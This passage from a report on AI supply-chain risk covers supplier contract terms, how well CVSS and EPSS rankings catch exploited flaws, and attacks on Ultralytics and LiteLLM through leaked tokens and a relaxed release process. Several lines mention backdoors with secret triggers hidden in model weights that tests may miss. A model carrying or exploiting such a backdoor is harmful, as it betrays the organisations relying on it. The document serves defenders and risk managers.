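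The insurer could also give the assistant the same 100 programming tasks every week and save the results. A sudden drop in the number of tasks it completes correctly would suggest that the supplier had changed the model, but wouldn't show why. A back door with a secret trigger would probably not affect the results.

**Contract terms.** A supplier that won't publish a fact may still agree to prove it privately. Foley suggests three alternatives: escrow, in which a neutral party holds the information and releases it under agreed conditions, a security review by an outside firm, or disclosure in stages under stricter confidentiality. It also recommends that contracts require:

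- notice of important changes before they reach live systems
- prompt warning of compromised components and data
- a promise that the records are materially accurate and complete
- audit rights and cooperation if inaccurate records contribute to a failure
- similar duties for the supplier's own subcontractors

Friedman and Leiserson describe a lighter demand that a secretive supplier might accept more readily. The supplier keeps the inventory to itself but must be able to work out quickly whether a newly discovered risk affects its product, and to answer customers' questions about particular components. Customers, however, have to take the supplier's word that the inventory exists and is good enough. Friedman and Leiserson suggest contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification as partial remedies. Foley similarly cautions that a supplier's own statements may not be sufficient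 evidence in a major lawsuit or forensic investigation.

If the insurer can get only one of these terms, it should probably choose quick warning of a compromise. It can switch the assistant off within minutes of a warning, but it could do little with a list of thousands of training sources. The supplier may refuse to promise even a quick warning, which is another reason to limit the assistant's access before negotiating.

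Friedman and Leiserson write that companies building AI systems should be reluctant to use components without readily available facts about identity, provenance and integrity. The same standard makes sense for a buyer, but the insurer should apply it only to the basics. Secret training data is a poor reason to switch suppliers, because many of the largest competitors keep theirs secret too. A supplier's refusal to identify the version in use or promise to report a breach is a better reason, since other suppliers may well do both.

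An open-weight model would give the insurer a hash and a version that changes only when the insurer's own staff change it. But the insurer would then have to secure and patch the servers that run the model, and it might know no more about the training data than before. It should score the replacement for consequence and likelihood, as it did the original. If the new model had the same unreviewed access to live software, the largest part of the danger would remain.

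## Does ranking by risk work, and how does it fail?

The insurer and the lender both assume that documenting models in order of risk will prepare them better than another order would. To test this, researchers could compare how quickly organisations that documented their models in different orders dealt with a compromise. No such study is at hand, nor is one that compares ranking methods for AI models. The nearest evidence concerns flaws in ordinary software. Security teams have more of these than they can fix, and researchers can check afterwards whether the flaws that attackers went on to use were ranked near the top.

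### How well rankings of software flaws work

Teams commonly use three public sources to choose which flaws to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list contains flaws that attackers have already exploited, and US federal civilian agencies must fix each one by a set date.

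Researchers judge these methods by two measures, which Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, define as follows:

coverage = exploited flaws chosen ÷ all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws chosen ÷ all flaws chosen

Fixing every flaw gives full coverage but is inefficient, because few flaws are exploited. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares two ways of choosing which of about 239,000 flaws to fix. Choosing every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 7 would mean fixing 50.7% of them, or about 121,000. This would cover 74.6% of the flaws exploited in the following 30 days, but only about 6% of the fixes would go to exploited flaws. Choosing by EPSS would give similar coverage by fixing only 6% of the flaws, or about 14,000, and 47% of those fixes would go to exploited flaws.

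Empirical Security, which develops EPSS and sells support for it, released version 5 on 15 June 2026. Its announcement, *EPSS V5 Is Here*, reports a score of 0.633 for the new version and 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect forecast would score 1.

An independent test found a smaller and less reliable advantage. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication, selected the top 5% by each method, and counted how many of those flaws CISA added to the KEV list in the next 180 days.

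| | Flaws published 17 March to December 2025 | Flaws published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws selected by each method | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws later added to the KEV list | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

A random 5% sample would have caught about two flaws in the first period and probably one or none in the second, so both methods beat chance. But each missed more than half of the flaws that mattered, and EPSS clearly outperformed the other method only in 2025.

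EPSS's efficiency in this test was 0.83%, far below Empirical Security's 47%, mainly because the two tests defined exploitation differently. Empirical Security counts any recorded activity, which it sees for around 12,000 flaws a month, while Martinuz and Ceravolo counted only new KEV entries. CISA's KEV list is also incomplete. The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader list of 4,599 flaws, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026).

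Shimizu and Hashimoto combined all three sources in a rule that selects a flaw if its CVSS score is at least 7 and it is either on the KEV list or has an EPSS score of at least 0.088. The rule achieved 85.6% coverage and 9.1% efficiency. Coverage is high partly because the rule includes flaws that CISA already knows attackers have used. Including them helps a team decide what to fix, but it is not forecasting.

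EPSS also gives low scores to many flaws before attackers use them. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, found that fewer than 20% of KEV flaws had scored above 0.5 before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no EPSS score by then. The missing scores are a serious problem, but the low ones matter less if a team uses EPSS to rank flaws, because most flaws score even lower. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's test, a score of 0.035 a week after publication put a flaw in the top 5%.

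### What carries over to AI models

The software results support judging likelihood as well as consequence. CVSS measures only severity, and adding evidence about what attackers do can save a great deal of work. The results also suggest that an organisation should expect its top group to miss many of the components that attackers will use, because a much better-informed ranking of software flaws missed many of the flaws that attackers used.

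Ties are a problem for both CVSS and AI rankings. CVSS scores have one decimal place, which allows 101 values. In the 2025 test, 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8 for the last 1,678 places on the CVSS list. Martinuz and Ceravolo favoured the flaws published first, and the list caught five. Other choices among the tied flaws could have made that number anything from three to nine. Multiplying two scores from 1 to 5 gives only 14 different results, so an organisation with 200 models will have many ties. It should choose a tie-breaking rule in advance, such as taking the model that needs the fewest hours first, so that the order doesn't depend on how somebody sorted the spreadsheet.

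The biggest difference is that nobody has a comparable record of which AI models attackers have compromised. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) explains that the third version of EPSS improved partly because its developers persuaded more organisations to share exploitation data. Empirical Security now trains its models on more than 19,000 exploited flaws. Most software flaws have a public identifier, so reports from different victims can refer to the same flaw. AI models often lack a consistent name, a victim may never notice a back door, and the same model can be harmless in one company but able to make payments in another.

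An organisation can't fill this gap from its own experience. If 1% of the insurer's 200 models were compromised each year, it would see two cases a year if it noticed both. If one or both were in its top 20%, that would be weak evidence that the ranking works, because a random 20% would contain at least one of them 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²).

The insurer can measure its response time without waiting for an attack. Every few months, someone could pick a component at random, pretend an attacker has altered it, and time how long the team takes to find the affected systems, call their owners and list the credentials to replace. Comparing documented components with undocumented ones would show how much time the records save, but not whether the insurer documented the right models first.

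### Three attacks on widely used AI software

Some of the best-documented AI supply-chain attacks targeted software that runs or connects to models. In December 2024, attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics, the image-recognition library. Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* puts the library's total downloads, not just those of infected copies, at almost 60 million. PyPI, the public index from which Python programs fetch packages, explains the attack in *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). The attackers first tampered with temporary files that the project's automatic build process reused, which put malicious code into two releases. They then published two more malicious releases with an old access token that nobody had revoked.

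LiteLLM, a gateway that lets programs use models from many suppliers, suffered two such attacks in 2026. Gateways are attractive targets because they often hold the keys to all those suppliers' services. In March, attackers obtained a LiteLLM publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner they had also compromised, and released two versions that stole credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites a count of 46,996 in 46 minutes by the research company FutureSearch. The sources differ on how long the versions were available, but both counts imply roughly 800 to 1,000 downloads a minute.

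Download counts can overstate the number of victims, since one build server can fetch a package hundreds of times. A better indication of the attack's reach is the 2,488 corporate domains that the security firm Hudson Rock linked to an archive of stolen data in August, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

LiteLLM then tightened its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade press article, describes signed images and a publishing account tied to one office laptop. Even so, on 21 October the company's own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026), so a customer who checked only the signature would have accepted it.

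The attacker got in through an experimental platform for AI agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), which summarises the company's investigation. Somebody had published the platform's master key by mistake on 27 May. Staff noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled that one. On 10 October the attacker used it to take a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's code repositories, then used that token to obtain two engineers' tokens. Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed its rules so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attacker triggered a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

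| | Ultralytics, December 2024 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Weak build process, then an old token | Token exposed through a compromised scanner | Leaked key to an experimental platform |
| Effect | Mined cryptocurrency | Stole credentials | Stole credentials |
| Time on PyPI | Up to about 12 hours per version | 46 minutes to 2.5 hours, depending on the source | Under two hours |
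| Known downloads of malicious versions | No reliable count | 46,996 to more than 119,000 | About 49,000 |

The 12 hours for Ultralytics come from Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

Ranking models one by one would not have caught any of these attacks, because none of them altered a model. An insurer that listed only models could have completed perfect records for its top 40 without mentioning LiteLLM, the gateway that connected them. The malicious code in the October release ran whenever Python started on a computer with LiteLLM installed, even if no program used it.

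Ranking every AI component would have worked better. A gateway that holds the keys to a claims-payment agent should inherit that agent's consequence score, which would have put LiteLLM near the top of the insurer's list. A detailed record would then have helped the insurer find the affected systems, but it would not have stopped the download.

Simple rules would have stopped most of the downloads. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March fetched the newest version automatically, and recommends lock files, which pin each package's version and hash. It also suggests refusing any package released in the last few days. A three-day wait would have avoided every malicious version in the table, since none stayed up for a full day. Security fixes need an exception, and the wait helps only if somebody inspects new releases during it.

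### Attackers enter through low-ranked components

LiteLLM's experimental platform looked unimportant because customers could have managed without it, but it held a token that allowed changes to all of the company's code. It would have ranked near the bottom by purpose and near the top by what an intruder could reach.

The remedy is to ask about every component, however minor, which credentials it holds and which networks it can reach. At 15 minutes each, checking the insurer's 160 lower-ranked models would take 40 hours. The insurer can use a model's rank to decide how much to write about it, but some protections should apply at every tier, such as narrow permissions, pinned versions and immediate cancellation of leaked keys.

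The insurer can also check a random sample of low-ranked components each quarter. If it examines 20 and finds no mistakes, the ratings are probably not wildly wrong, but as many as 14% of them could still be too low. (At that error rate, a sample of 20 would contain no mistakes about 5% of the time.)

### Owners understate the risk

An owner who rates a model as high-risk may have to spend 20 hours on its record and accept a review every quarter, while rating it as low-risk takes a minute, so owners have a reason to underrate their models. We have no measurement of how often they do this, but agencies reported no high-risk systems at all in California's first inventory, which shows how badly self-reporting can go wrong.

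As with the inventory, owners should supply the facts and someone else should rate the risk. An owner may describe an agent as "mostly read-only", but the payment system's access list will show whether it can issue refunds. The security team can also do most of the documentation, so that a high rating creates less work for the owner.

It is better to keep a rating from an interested party, such as a component's owner, and record who gave it than to discard it. Most of the CVSS scores in Martinuz and Ceravolo's test came from organisations other than the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and these can include the makers of the faulty software. When the researchers discarded those scores, the number of flaws caught by CVSS fell from five to one in 2025 and from four to none in 2026, because many flaws no longer had a score.

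### Reviewers disagree

None of the studies reviewed here measures how consistently different people rate the same AI model. In software, ratings of the same flaw can differ enough to change its rank. CVE-2025-68613 had a CVSS score of 9.9 from one organisation and 8.8 from the National Vulnerability Database. When the second score replaced the first, the flaw dropped out of the top 5%. Two months later, CISA added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list.

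Replacing people with a language model doesn't obviously help. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on automated testing of software flaws, cites research in which language models answered the questions in SSVC's decision tree. Their answers were consistently too high and agreed poorly with experts' answers.

The insurer can measure its own consistency by having two reviewers rate the same 50 models separately. Suppose each puts ten in the top group, and six models are on both lists. The reviewers then disagree about eight models and agree about 42, or 84%. This sounds good, but they would agree about 68% by chance alone, because each leaves out 80% of the models (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

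kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. At 0.5, the result depends too much on who reviews the model. The reviewers should go through the eight disputed models and find out why they disagreed. If one thought an agent could make payments and the other didn't, they need to check its permissions. If they knew the same facts but understood "moderate damage" differently, the scale needs clearer definitions.

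### Rankings go out of date

A flaw's estimated likelihood of exploitation can change within weeks. The EPSS score of CVE-2025-68613 rose from 0.035 a week after publication to 0.638 after 30 days. Of the flaws in EPSS's top 5% at 30 days in 2025, 13.5% had not been there at seven days. The equivalent share for CVSS was 24.6%.

An AI model's consequence can change just as quickly. The insurer should review the affected score whenever one of these events occurs.

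| Event | What to review |
|---|---|
| A model gains a tool, broader credentials or the right to act without approval | Consequence |
| A model gains access to new or more sensitive data | Consequence |
| Another system or group of users starts to depend on a component | Consequence, including that of its parent model and libraries |
| An experiment goes live or joins a shared network | Both scores |
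| Engineers retrain a model, add an adapter or install a new version | Likelihood |
| A component changes supplier or publisher | Likelihood |
| Somebody leaks a key, or a supplier or hub reports a breach | Likelihood for everything the intruder could have changed |
| Researchers publish an attack on a component | Likelihood |
| Managers relax a safeguard, even temporarily | Both scores, with a date for restoring it |
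| The owner leaves | All facts that only the owner had confirmed |

People forget to report such events, so the insurer should detect them automatically where it can. The system that grants permissions can notify the security team whenever it gives an AI component a new one. LiteLLM's temporary release rules show why exceptions need an end date, and its leaked key shows why somebody must check that an urgent task was finished. A yearly review should catch some of the events the triggers missed.

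### Documenting shared components first

Ranking sometimes fails because it starts with models or systems. An alternative is to document the components that many systems share, such as gateways, libraries and base models, before any individual system.

The March attack is a strong argument for this. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* (2026) found 2,337 software packages that depended directly on LiteLLM. Only 283 had version rules that protected them, and the other 88% would have accepted a malicious version. FutureSearch didn't trace indirect dependencies, so the attack's true reach was larger. Recording a shared component once can also save many teams work. If 30 of the insurer's systems use a gateway and each team needs two hours to find out which version it has, an alert takes 60 hours of work. A central record that took ten hours to compile would save more time than that on the first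 alert.

But a widely used component can still do little damage, as with a base model used for a dozen canteen menus. Popular software also has many people watching it. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM in March, the first 79 minutes after the upload. Nobody outside the insurer is watching the claims agent its engineers built, so the insurer may be the only one who could notice an attack on it. The insurer also has to list its systems before it can tell which components they share.

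Giving shared components the consequence score of the systems they affect answers the first objection and provides most of the benefit of this strategy. If a gateway and a payment agent then have similar scores, the insurer should usually document the gateway first, because its record helps with more systems. But a payment agent with a much higher score shouldn't wait until the insurer has documented every minor library.

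### Recording everything automatically

A more radical alternative is to skip the ranking and have software keep a brief record of every component. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a proposal for automated discovery, continuously updated catalogues and monitoring of running software. The reasoning is that AI will generate many small, short-lived applications whose flaws never appear in a public register. People could not rank these applications by hand before they disappeared.

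Two recent attacks support the idea. After the March attack, NHS England (2026) told organisations to check for two LiteLLM versions, which requires only a list of names and version numbers. In May, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package. LiteLLM could rule out any effect on its own software because it knew that the software reached Mistral's models without that package (*Security Update*, 2026). A list of models would have been misleading here, because a company could use Mistral's models safely without the package, or be at risk from a copy of the package on a forgotten computer.

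Automatic records are incomplete. Tools identify software packages well, but they fill in few of the AI-specific fields and can't look inside a hosted model. They can also miss software. If a temporary build server installs a malicious package at noon and is deleted along with it ten minutes later, a nightly scan might not find the package, but the thief would still have the server's passwords. The insurer would need a log of every installation to catch this.

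These three attacks may also make automatic records look better than they are. Investigators could find the malicious code because it was in ordinary software packages. A back door in a model's weights could go unnoticed for years, and a list of version numbers would do little to reveal it. To find one, the insurer would have to test the model and trace its training data, which it can do for only a few models.

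An automatic record is still the better place to start, because it takes little effort and would have helped in all three cases, but it doesn't remove the need for a ranking. After the October attack, the thief was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours. If the insurer's record had listed 60 affected systems, its staff would have had to decide whose credentials to replace first, and a list of package versions doesn't show which of the 60 can make payments.
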